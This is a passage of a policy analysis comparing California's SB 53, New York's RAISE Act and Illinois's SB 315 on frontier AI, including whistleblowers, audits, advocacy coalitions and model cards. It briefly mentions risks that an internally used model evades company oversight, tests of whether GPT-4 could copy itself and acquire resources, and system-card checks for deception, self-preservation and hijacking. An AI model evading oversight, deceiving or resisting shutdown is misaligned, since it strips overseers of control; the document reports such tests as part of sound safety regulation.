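This definition might not cover the hacking result at Larkfield, the hypothetical developer whose model helps users break into a hospital's network. Wiener's July draft listed the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the enacted version covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision. If a criminal has to coax the model through each step, Larkfield could argue that a human was supervising it. If the model gets into the network by itself after one instruction, the result is much more likely to count, provided that an attack could cause harm on the required scale. The definition does not cover the model's bias against job applicants with foreign-sounding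 names.

Legislators excluded several other risks. A developer can ignore information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This follows the experts' advice to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what search engines and other older technologies already make possible. The law also leaves out lawful federal government activity, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and falls in share value.

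### Safety frameworks

Every large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover outside testing, relevant national and international standards, protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) against theft, responses to critical safety incidents, and the risk that a model used internally might get around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe the internal governance that ensures the company follows these processes, and how the company decides when to update the framework.

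The company can largely choose how demanding its framework is. Larkfield might promise to test whether its model can take over a simulated hospital network unaided, and to delay release if it succeeds in more than one attempt in ten. The Attorney General could seek a penalty if Larkfield released the model after it succeeded in three attempts out of ten. Or Larkfield might promise to "consider cyber risks and take appropriate measures", which would be much harder to break. The July draft required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail", but the enacted law only requires them to describe how they "approach" each topic.

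A developer can also change its framework, which it must review at least once a year. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Larkfield could apparently relax its hospital test, release the model the next day and publish the change almost a month later. But it would have to publish its transparency report with the model, and an attentive reader might notice something missing from it.

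### Transparency reports, false statements and redactions

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Most of this would appear in an ordinary product announcement.

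Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and describe any other steps they took under the framework. If Larkfield's revenue were $200 million instead of more than $500 million, it could omit all of this, even if its model were just as dangerous. Developers in both tiers can put the information in a model card or system card instead of writing a separate document.

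Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large ones also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances do not break the rule. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. The smaller Larkfield would still have a legal duty to publish its short report and avoid false statements, but the Attorney General could not fine it under this law for failing to do so.

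Developers may redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask to see the unredacted documents. SB 53 has no such clause, although a court might order a company to produce the full text in a lawsuit.

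### Whistleblowers

SB 53 began as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In April, its sponsors told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that AI workers needed special protection. California already barred employers from punishing people who reported violations of the law, and in older industries a serious hazard usually violates some regulation. But AI companies had few regulations to violate, so an employee who reported a danger might have had no protection. Broad non-disclosure agreements made the problem worse.

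The enacted law protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the disclosure rules. They can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the law does not list journalists.

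If a worker sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A worker who wins can recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and brief their officers and directors every quarter, except any who are accused in the report.

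California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees, and it protects more of their reports now that SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to break its published framework. An engineer who learns that Larkfield skipped a promised test can report it even if safety is not part of her job. If she reports a danger that violates neither the law nor the framework, she probably has less protection than a colleague on the safety team.

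### CalCompute

The least controversial part of SB 53 is the plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research, preferably within the University of California. CalCompute might help to close the gap between companies and universities, which the Senate committee illustrated with newspaper figures. Meta was trying to acquire 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's natural language processing group had 68. In 2022, companies produced 32 significant machine learning models and universities produced three.

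CalCompute could give outside researchers the means to check some of what developers disclose, which neither a safety framework nor a transparency report does. But SB 53 only creates a group of fourteen people to write a plan for it by January 2027, with four members from universities and national laboratories, three from labour organisations, three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates, and four technical experts. This part of the law takes effect only if legislators fund it. The CalCompute proposal probably helped attract supporters with little interest in catastrophic risk, though it is hard to tell how much.

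### What legislators took out

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen cuts, and the table shows the four most important for people outside the companies. It also shows the loss of a duty to explain release decisions. The committee had widened that duty in July.

| Subject | Draft after the July changes | Enacted law | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Anyone who wants proof that a developer follows its framework |
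| Largest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | The Attorney General, when facing a rich repeat offender |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees generally, plus contractors and advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Only employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Outside testers, and staff in other jobs |
| Risks from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for the state | Researchers, journalists and the public |
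| Decision to release a model | Published reasons | No such duty | Readers who want to know why test results did not stop a release |

The audits were probably the greatest loss, even though none would have taken place before 2030. Auditors would have checked whether a company had substantially complied with its framework and identified any passages too vague to assess, which would have discouraged promises to "take appropriate measures". In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared companies that assess themselves with students who grade their own exams. It chose 2030 because there were few qualified AI auditors, and it hoped a firm date would encourage more people to enter the field. Without the audit requirement, the public has to trust developers, because SB 53 provides few ways to verify what they write.

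The July proposal reserved its maximum fine of $10 million for a company that knowingly created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and had done so before. A first violation of that kind carried a fine of up to $1 million. Less serious violations carried up to $100,000, or $10,000 if they were accidental and harmless, and a company could avoid the smallest fine by correcting its first such mistake within 30 days. Legislators replaced these tiers with a single limit of $1 million, with the size of the fine depending on the severity of the violation.

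The final version of SB 53 is more lenient towards the worst offenders and, at least on paper, harsher towards careless ones. The maximum fine for a company that knowingly endangers people for a second time fell by 90%. If Larkfield accidentally published a document two weeks late, its maximum fine would be $1 million instead of the earlier version's $10,000, although a court would presumably impose far less.

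Contractors lost protection, although they do much of the model testing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the change left out auditors and red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. An outside tester who found that Larkfield had hidden a dangerous result would have to rely on other laws, or on a contract the company had probably drafted. The committee mentioned only contractors, but the new definition also excluded regular employees who didn't work on safety.

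### The supporters

By the hearing on 11 September 2025, SB 53 had 54 registered supporters. The list has 56 entries, but Encode, formerly Encode Justice, appears three times under different names. Nine organisations, all business groups, registered opposition, four of them only if the bill was not amended.

Committee lists from April and July show when supporters joined. The table counts each organisation once and sorts it by its main cause, though a few placements are debatable.

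| Main cause | April | July | September | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of advanced AI | 9 | 14 | 15 | Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research |
| Children and young people | 0 | 4 | 13 | Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction |
| Privacy and accountability of technology companies | 2 | 5 | 8 | Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action |
| Companies and investors | 1 | 5 | 7 | Anthropic, Elicit |
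| Labour | 0 | 2 | 3 | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California |
| Other or mixed | 4 | 8 | 8 | Encode, University of California |
| Total | 16 | 38 | 54 | |

Safety-focused groups made up more than half of the early supporters but little more than a quarter by September, when groups concerned with children and young people were almost as numerous. Of the sixteen supporters added after July, nine were groups concerned with children and young people. They joined in the same summer that the bill lost its provisions for audits and public assessments of internal use. They may have cared little about those provisions or not followed the changes closely.

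These counts are a poor measure of influence, because a single research laboratory at New York University counts as much as a federation of unions, and the nine opponents include trade associations that each speak for many companies. The supporters also did not all reach their positions independently. Twelve of the thirteen groups that work on children and young people also signed a joint letter that Encode helped to lead, so the growth in support may reflect good organising as much as a sudden interest in frontier models.

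Several well-known rights groups are missing from the list, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. So are the AI Now Institute, DAIR, Data & Society and the Center for Democracy & Technology, though some of these had called for more transparency from AI companies. These groups did not necessarily oppose the bill, since the list covers only positions registered with one committee, and a national organisation with a small staff may not register a position on every state bill it supports. Still, SB 53's support from harms-focused advocates came mainly from those who work on children, labour and privacy. No major civil rights organisation that works mainly on racial discrimination registered support.

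The growth in SB 53's support during 2025 cannot show whether replacing liability with disclosure broadened the coalition behind SB 1047, because lists of supporters normally lengthen as a bill moves through hearings and its sponsors collect letters. Testing this would require comparing the two bills' final lists name by name and finding out which groups had declined to support SB 1047 because of its liability provisions. Some of the coalition was not new, since two of SB 53's three sponsors had also backed SB 1047.

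Opposition also grew once the bill required disclosure. The Senate committee had received no objections in April, when SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 before Wiener added the disclosure duties in July. The Senate's final vote on 13 September was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The earlier unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers find disclosure easy to accept, though the final majority was still large.

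### What child-safety groups wanted from the bill

On 24 September, five days before Newsom signed SB 53, a coalition of 23 organisations urged him in a letter to do so. Encode (2025) wrote the letter with Design It For Us, a youth-led campaign on social media. Eighteen of the signatories had already registered their support with the Assembly, and the others included Suicide Awareness Voices of Education. The signatories argued that California should not repeat the mistakes it had made with social media, and they hardly mentioned biological weapons or loss of control.

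They wrote that fifteen years earlier, policymakers had failed to see what social media would do to young people, and that some of the same companies were now leading the race to build advanced AI. If rules like SB 53's had existed then, whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar could have come forward years sooner without fear of retaliation. Officials would have known what the companies were doing, or refusing to do, to protect the public.

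The signatories also explained why child-safety groups cared about a law on frontier models. Large internet companies were already building their most advanced models into existing services, which gave millions of young people direct access to them. A rule for the largest developers would therefore reach products that children used every day.

The argument about timing is persuasive, because it is easier to require a company to keep records and protect whistleblowers before its products have harmed anyone than to reconstruct afterwards what it knew. SB 53's weak point is its definition of danger. Social media harmed teenagers individually over many years, so it would not have met a test that requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. A similar law for social media in 2010 would not have made the platforms publish research on depression or eating disorders. It would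 have protected an employee who reported such research only if the company had also broken one of the disclosure rules.

The same problem arises with chatbots. If Larkfield's staff found that its model encouraged some lonely teenagers to hurt themselves, the company could leave this out of its transparency report. The coalition may have thought that a first law on catastrophes would make it easier to pass a second one on children. That is a reasonable strategy, but the coalition did not state it explicitly in the letter.

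Some of the letter also described an older version of the bill. The signatories praised a requirement that developers justify their safety decisions, but the clause they cited had since become the rule about system cards. They correctly wrote that companies would report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but later in the letter they named the Attorney General instead. The child-safety groups may therefore have expected SB 53 to require somewhat more than the version Newsom was about to sign.

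### Industry's objections

The most detailed criticism came from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, which wrote jointly in July and September. They argued that legislators should regulate risky models instead of large developers, because a test based on size covered harmless models from big companies and missed dangerous ones from small companies. The governor's experts partly agreed, and thought a computing threshold might work best as an easy first filter for deciding which developers deserved closer attention.

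SB 53 filters companies first by computing power and then by revenue, which is an even weaker indicator of danger. Legislators conceded in the text that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that California might then need another law. The practical argument for these thresholds is that a company can easily find out whether it has crossed them. With a threshold based on capabilities, somebody would have to test the model before knowing whether the law applied, and there was no agreed way to do this.

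The business groups were also inconsistent about flexibility. They said the law needed to adapt as the technology changed, but objected when an earlier draft let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer. They had a fair point that an official without technical expertise should not decide alone whom the law covers. Under the final law, a state department recommends changes and the Legislature decides, which gives the groups more protection but is likely to be slower.

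The business groups had a stronger argument about companies that modify other people's models. If Larkfield released an open model and a stranger removed its safeguards, Larkfield might not know about a later attack, let alone be able to report it within 15 days. Legislators excluded harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. But they did not plainly grant the groups' request to exempt the original developer from duties relating to versions that an unaffiliated party has substantially changed.

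The Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and complained that developers would have to plan for hypothetical disasters while neglecting real harm. Many advocates focused on present harms have made a similar complaint about safety research. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also reproduced the group's criticism of a $100 million computing-cost threshold, which the July draft no longer used. SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so they can resolve much of the vagueness themselves.

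The three business groups' complaint about large fines for paperwork errors became stronger when legislators removed the smaller fines and 30-day correction period that the July proposal had included. But $1 million is only the maximum, the amount must reflect the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A company with revenue above $500 million can also afford to have someone track its deadlines.

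The business groups had a different objection to the whistleblower rules. They argued that California already had strong protections and should not rewrite them for one industry, citing state rules on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They also warned that researchers often disagree about what is dangerous, so employees would interpret "specific and substantial danger" differently. The sponsors' argument from April answers the first point, since most of the existing protections depend on a violation of law and the most worrying conduct at an AI company might be legal. The second point is true, but an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. A stricter test would require workers to settle a scientific dispute before they could safely report a danger.

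Industry groups won several concessions in the negotiations but still opposed the bill at the end. In July, they had asked to use existing model cards, to exclude publicly available information from the definition of catastrophic risk, and to punish false statements only if they were intentional or reckless. They got the first two, and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith is close to the third. They had also objected to classing contractors as employees and suggested a definition that would still have protected both, but legislators went further and removed contractors altogether.

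## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law that followed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban, and much of the final statute repeats California's wording. Illinois adopted most of the same text in 2026 and added a requirement for annual independent audits, which legislators in the other two states had proposed and then dropped.

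### The bill that passed in June 2025

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, who had worked at the data company Palantir and at several startups, sponsored the RAISE Act. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said that AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He thought they were skipping the right checks and releasing models without public safety cards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted the RAISE Act among state bills that had moved from liability towards transparency after the controversy over SB 1047.

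The June bill still kept much of SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing power for such models. It also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output. Coverage did not depend on revenue, so the bill would have applied to a company like Safe Superintelligence, which Transformer gave as an example of a developer that may be training very large models without yet earning revenue.

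Before releasing a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests, and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not release the model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

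Suppose that tests at Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, show that its model can shut down a chain of hospitals by itself after one instruction, and that more than 100 patients might die as a result. Under the June bill, Larkfield could not have released the model on 1 June unless its safeguards had reduced the risk to a reasonable level. Ranjit Singh, who directs a programme at Data & Society, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

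Legislators weakened the bill considerably before it reached the governor. The first Senate print, from March 2025, required annual independent audits and protected whistleblowers, including contractors who worked on the risk of critical harm. An amended Senate print kept both provisions, but legislators removed them shortly before the vote. The March draft also allowed fines of up to 5% of a developer's total spending on computing power for its frontier models, or 15% for a repeat violation. Legislators replaced these percentages with limits of $10 million and $30 million. The limits are the same under both formulas for a developer that has spent $200 million. For one that has spent $2 billion, the change cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $100 million to $10 million.

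### Supporters and opponents

Labour groups, startups and investors supported the bill, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who has warned about catastrophic risks from AI. Transformer also cites a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed it.

Gounardes was well placed to bring in people who worked on present harms because he had already steered measures to protect children on social media through the legislature. He also promoted the RAISE Act in terms of child safety. In a statement on the day the Senate passed it, Gounardes (2025) asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags, and if not, why they would let the child use a very powerful AI without basic safeguards.

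Bores had sent the leading AI companies a draft about a year before the governor had to decide, and a second one in December 2024. Some gave him substantive comments. Others did not respond at the time and later spent money to defeat the bill. Bores singled out Californian venture capital groups. He compared their approach to that of the tobacco and oil industries.

Transformer found that one campaign group, the American Innovators Network, had committed at least $300,000 to fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs the network, whose spending included:

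- lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000, one of which covered recruiting local people, online petitions and community outreach;
- almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the RAISE Act, which appeared more than 6 million times from late June;
- between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook advertisements from June to early August, which appeared about 2 million times.

Some of the Facebook advertisements described the bill as bad for startups and supplied a form letter to send to Hochul. This argument was as weak as it was against SB 1047, which had a similar cost threshold. The network also spent little on making it, since its whole known budget was a small fraction of the largest fine a single developer could have faced. In December, a group of parents who supported the bill complained that Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC (a political committee that can spend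 unlimited sums), had also begun a large campaign against it.

The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. Chamber of Progress wrote to her that there was no demonstrated urgency to act on such a scale. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, later listed the act among the ten worst state AI policies, along with Colorado's law against AI discrimination, New York's rules on algorithmic pricing and Nevada's restrictions on AI in mental healthcare. Harms-focused and safety-focused advocates may disagree about which of these laws matters most, but they often face the same opponents, which gives them a practical reason to cooperate.

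### The parents' letter

On 12 December 2025, more than 150 New York parents urged Hochul to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of AI chatbots and social media. In their letter, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), the parents made much the same comparison with social media as the coalition of child-safety groups had in California.

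The New York parents also claimed that if a company discovered its model encouraged self-harm in minors, the bill would require it to hold the model back until it had fixed the problem. They listed encouraging self-harm alongside helping with biological weapons as examples of a "catastrophic failure mode".

The June text gives this claim very little support. A company that linked its chatbot to one child's death, or to twenty, would have been far below the threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. But unlike SB 53, the bill did not require the harm to come from a single incident. A chatbot with many millions of users might contribute to 100 deaths or serious injuries over several years, and the attorney general could have tried to add these cases together. The state would then have had to show that the chatbot acted without meaningful human intervention, although a teenager was talking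 to it. It would also have had to show that a human who wrote the same messages would have committed a crime, such as New York's crime of intentionally causing or aiding a suicide. A court would probably have been sceptical of the parents' reading, though it was not impossible.

The parents were also inconsistent about what sort of law they were defending. They praised the bill for relying on transparency instead of prescriptive mandates, and assured Hochul that it would create no new bureaucracy. Yet the ban on release, which they considered crucial, is a mandate. Without the ban, a company could publish the finding that its model encourages self-harm and release the model anyway. The parents were therefore less committed to disclosure than their description of the bill suggests.

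### What the governor changed

In New York, the governor can ask legislators to amend a bill they have already passed. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, a week after the parents wrote to her, but she made her approval conditional on an amendment, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Four days after the signing, Berman and Oberfield (2025) reported in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that she wanted developers to publish frameworks that followed standardised criteria. They thought the agreed changes had considerably reduced the bill's reach.

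It was hard to tell that month which provisions had survived, because Hochul had signed the June text together with an agreement to replace it. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, became law on 27 March 2026 and repealed the earlier article in full. The table compares S. 8828 with the two main versions of 2025.

| | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed in June and signed in December 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
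|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Scale of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, from one incident |
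| Release despite unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Forbidden | No restriction |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, but for fewer incidents |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
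| Largest penalty | 5% of computing costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The June text was due to take effect ninety days after Hochul signed it, on about 19 March 2026. Eight days later, she signed the amendment that postponed the law until January 2027. On a literal reading, for about a week New York apparently had a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

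The final statute partly addresses Hochul's complaint about specificity by listing ten topics that a safety framework must cover. It is slightly stricter than SB 53 on this point, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. But a lack of specificity does not justify cutting the penalties by 90%, or letting developers release a model they know is unreasonably dangerous. Larkfield can publish an alarming summary of its tests and still release the model on 1 June, unless its own framework rules this out.

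The bill's sponsors got a shorter reporting deadline than California's (72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents), but the amendment narrowed the kinds of incident that a developer has to report. Suppose that thieves copy the weights of Larkfield's model and nobody has yet been harmed. The June text would have required Larkfield to report the theft if it clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final text, unauthorised access to model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A state that wants early warning of catastrophes would presumably want to know about a theft before anyone uses the stolen model.

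The amendment also adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires the harm to come from a single incident. This rules out the parents' reading, because deaths that accumulate over several years do not count.

Hochul's amendment added a state office to implement the law, which neither SB 53 nor the June bill contained. Every large developer must file a statement with this office disclosing its contacts and main owners, and renew it at least every two years. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The requirement falls short of licensing because the office has no power to reject a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

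The office may matter more as a reader of what companies submit. Large developers must fund it, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such requirement. The office must review every incident report from a developer and, from 2028, publish an annual report with anonymised findings. It can also write regulations and consider further reporting or publication duties. New York could therefore demand more disclosure without a new vote in the legislature, if the additions fit the law's purpose of addressing catastrophic risk. The office could probably ask for more about Larkfield's hospital tests, but not about the job applicants whom its model marks down.

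Legislators in New York, like those in California a year earlier, passed a bill with duties beyond disclosure, and the governor would not accept it. This is evidence that elected representatives will vote for more than disclosure, but only moderate evidence, because New York's legislators knew that Hochul could ask for amendments, and some may have voted for the ban without expecting it to last. They had also removed the audits and whistleblower protections before she became involved.

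### An Illinois bill for both groups

In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech proposed a law that would have openly served both groups of advocates. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* treated catastrophic risks and risks to children as two kinds of "covered risk" and would have imposed similar disclosure duties for each. Frontier developers would have had to publish how they managed catastrophic risks, and companies with large chatbots would have had to publish how they managed risks to children.

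A child safety risk was a foreseeable and material risk that a chatbot would treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. The definition expressly included self-harm. The duties applied to chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and a provider with at least $25 million in revenue, a twentieth of the revenue threshold for large frontier developers. Before adding a new model to such a chatbot, the provider had to publish summaries of its child safety assessments. It also had to tell the attorney general within 15 days if a minor died or was injured because of a child safety risk.

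Under Didech's bill, Larkfield would have had to publish a summary of any finding that its chatbot encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act let it omit such findings. Didech's bill also prohibited the use or release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, but it had no such prohibition for chatbots that endangered children. Even this bill would not have given the New York parents the rule they thought they were getting, and it did nothing for people who face discrimination.

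### SB 315 and its audits

SB 315, the bill Illinois enacted, contains neither the child safety duties nor the ban on release. Didech also sponsored it in the House. It had sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and completed its passage in May 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, surrounded by lawmakers and advocates. At the ceremony, the Daily Herald reported, Didech compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which governments had made safer without banning them. He also said that the harms in question were not theoretical, a claim that is easier to support for the injuries to children in his earlier bill than for the catastrophes in SB 315.

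The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risks, frontier models and large developers just as California and New York do. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, but also requires summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable. As in New York, incident reports are due within 72 hours and penalties are limited to $1 million and $3 million. Like SB 53, the bill that the state Senate passed protects employees who deal with critical safety incidents if they report a danger. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the enacted version includes whistleblower protections.

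From January 2028, every large frontier developer must also hire an independent auditor once a year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may allow this only on its own premises and forbid copying. In the report, the auditor must explain whether the developer has substantially complied with its disclosure duties, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the audit method and the auditor's conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

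Much of this repeats the audit clause that New York's legislators had deleted from the RAISE Act, including a passage on whether the developer has given senior staff real authority over compliance. All three states considered annual audits, but only Illinois enacted them. Its start date is two years earlier than the one in California's July 2025 draft. California's drafters had worried that there were too few qualified auditors. If that is still true in 2028, developers may have to choose among a handful of firms that depend on their business. The rule on financial interests may not prevent that dependence, because the law expressly allows developers to pay their auditors.

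Morrison Foerster calls these "safety audits", but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) more accurately describes them as compliance audits. The auditor checks whether Larkfield did what the law and its own framework required. The auditor can use unpublished results to check whether the company kept a precise promise, such as a limit on successful attempts in its hospital test, but almost anything might count as substantial compliance with a vague one. California's draft would have required auditors to point out passages too vague to assess, and the Illinois law has no such requirement. An audit makes a precise promise much more credible, but it may also give companies another reason not to make one.

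The three laws now compare as follows:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | None | At least every two years | At least every year |
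| Largest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated. The shared definitions are certainly deliberate, but legislators can copy a neighbour's statute without coordinating, and New York began with a quite different bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a wider consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty, so a large developer can hardly avoid all of them. A company that operates nationwide will probably prepare one set of documents that satisfies the strictest state on each point.

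New York and Illinois also planned for possible federal rules. New York's office can let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, but the developer's other duties continue. Illinois can accept federal rules in place of its whole law only if they require independent audits at least as strict as its own.

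## Model documentation: what developers are asked to publish about each model

Researchers who worked on bias devised model cards, which SB 53 accepts in place of a separate transparency report. They did so years before any company used such a document to report on biological weapons. Two of them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, later helped write "Stochastic Parrots".

### Datasheets and model cards

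*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Gebru and six colleagues, proposes that anyone who releases a dataset for machine learning should answer a standard list of questions about it. The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet on its operating conditions and test results. The questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Many of them concern people, such as whether the dataset identifies groups by age or gender, whether the individuals in it consented and can withdraw their consent, and who collected the data and how much they were paid. Advocates for privacy, for workers and for people who face discrimination could all use the answers.

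Mitchell and eight colleagues, including Gebru, applied the idea to trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their model card is a page or two long and has nine parts: basic details, intended use, factors that may affect accuracy (such as groups of people or types of camera), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats.

The quantitative analyses were the main innovation, because developers had to report results separately for each group and for combinations of groups. Suppose that a face recognition system is right 98% of the time for one group and 68% of the time for another, and that the first group supplies nine-tenths of the test photographs. Its overall accuracy is 95%, which conceals a failure rate of almost a third for the second group. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru found a gap like this in commercial software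 that guessed people's gender from their faces. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Mitchell and colleagues included two sample cards. One showed that when a smile detector identified a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The other showed that an early version of a filter for toxic comments performed poorly on comments with words like "gay" and "lesbian".

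### Tests for weapons, hacking and autonomy

A table of error rates describes a chatbot, which does thousands of tasks, less well than it describes a smile detector, which does one. This is partly why developers of general-purpose models began to write more about what people might do with them, and why the documents grew longer.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) is an early example of documentation that covers both present harms and catastrophic risks. OpenAI discussed stereotypes and worse service for some groups, and it also had outside experts test whether the model could help people make weapons or attack computers. They found that GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone build a weapon of mass destruction, although it could make the relevant information easier to find. It could draft phishing emails but was poor at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Alignment Research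 Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help, and found it ineffective at both.

OpenAI also withheld the model's size, the computing power used to train it and how it built the training data, citing competition and safety. It had described all of these for GPT-3 three years earlier. Safety-focused advocates therefore got test results in the same month that OpenAI stopped publishing the information about training data that creators and privacy groups wanted.

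Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which is about 120 pages long, shows how much the format had changed. Companies have released much stronger models since then, but academic researchers scored the Claude 4 models in the newest edition of their transparency index, so the card can be compared with that score.

| Part of the card | What Anthropic describes | Who can use it |
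|---|---|---|
| Training data | Types of source, including public web pages, third-party data and data from users who opted in | Creators and privacy groups, though it does not list individual works |
| Child safety and bias | Responses to harmful requests involving children; political and social bias | Children's groups and advocates against discrimination |
| Misuse of agents | Whether people can hijack or abuse the model when it operates a computer | Both groups |
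| Alignment | Signs of deception, self-preservation or hidden goals | Safety-focused advocates |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests related to biological weapons, hacking and autonomous research | Safety-focused advocates |
| Model welfare | Whether the model might have experiences or preferences that matter morally | Neither group, for the most part |

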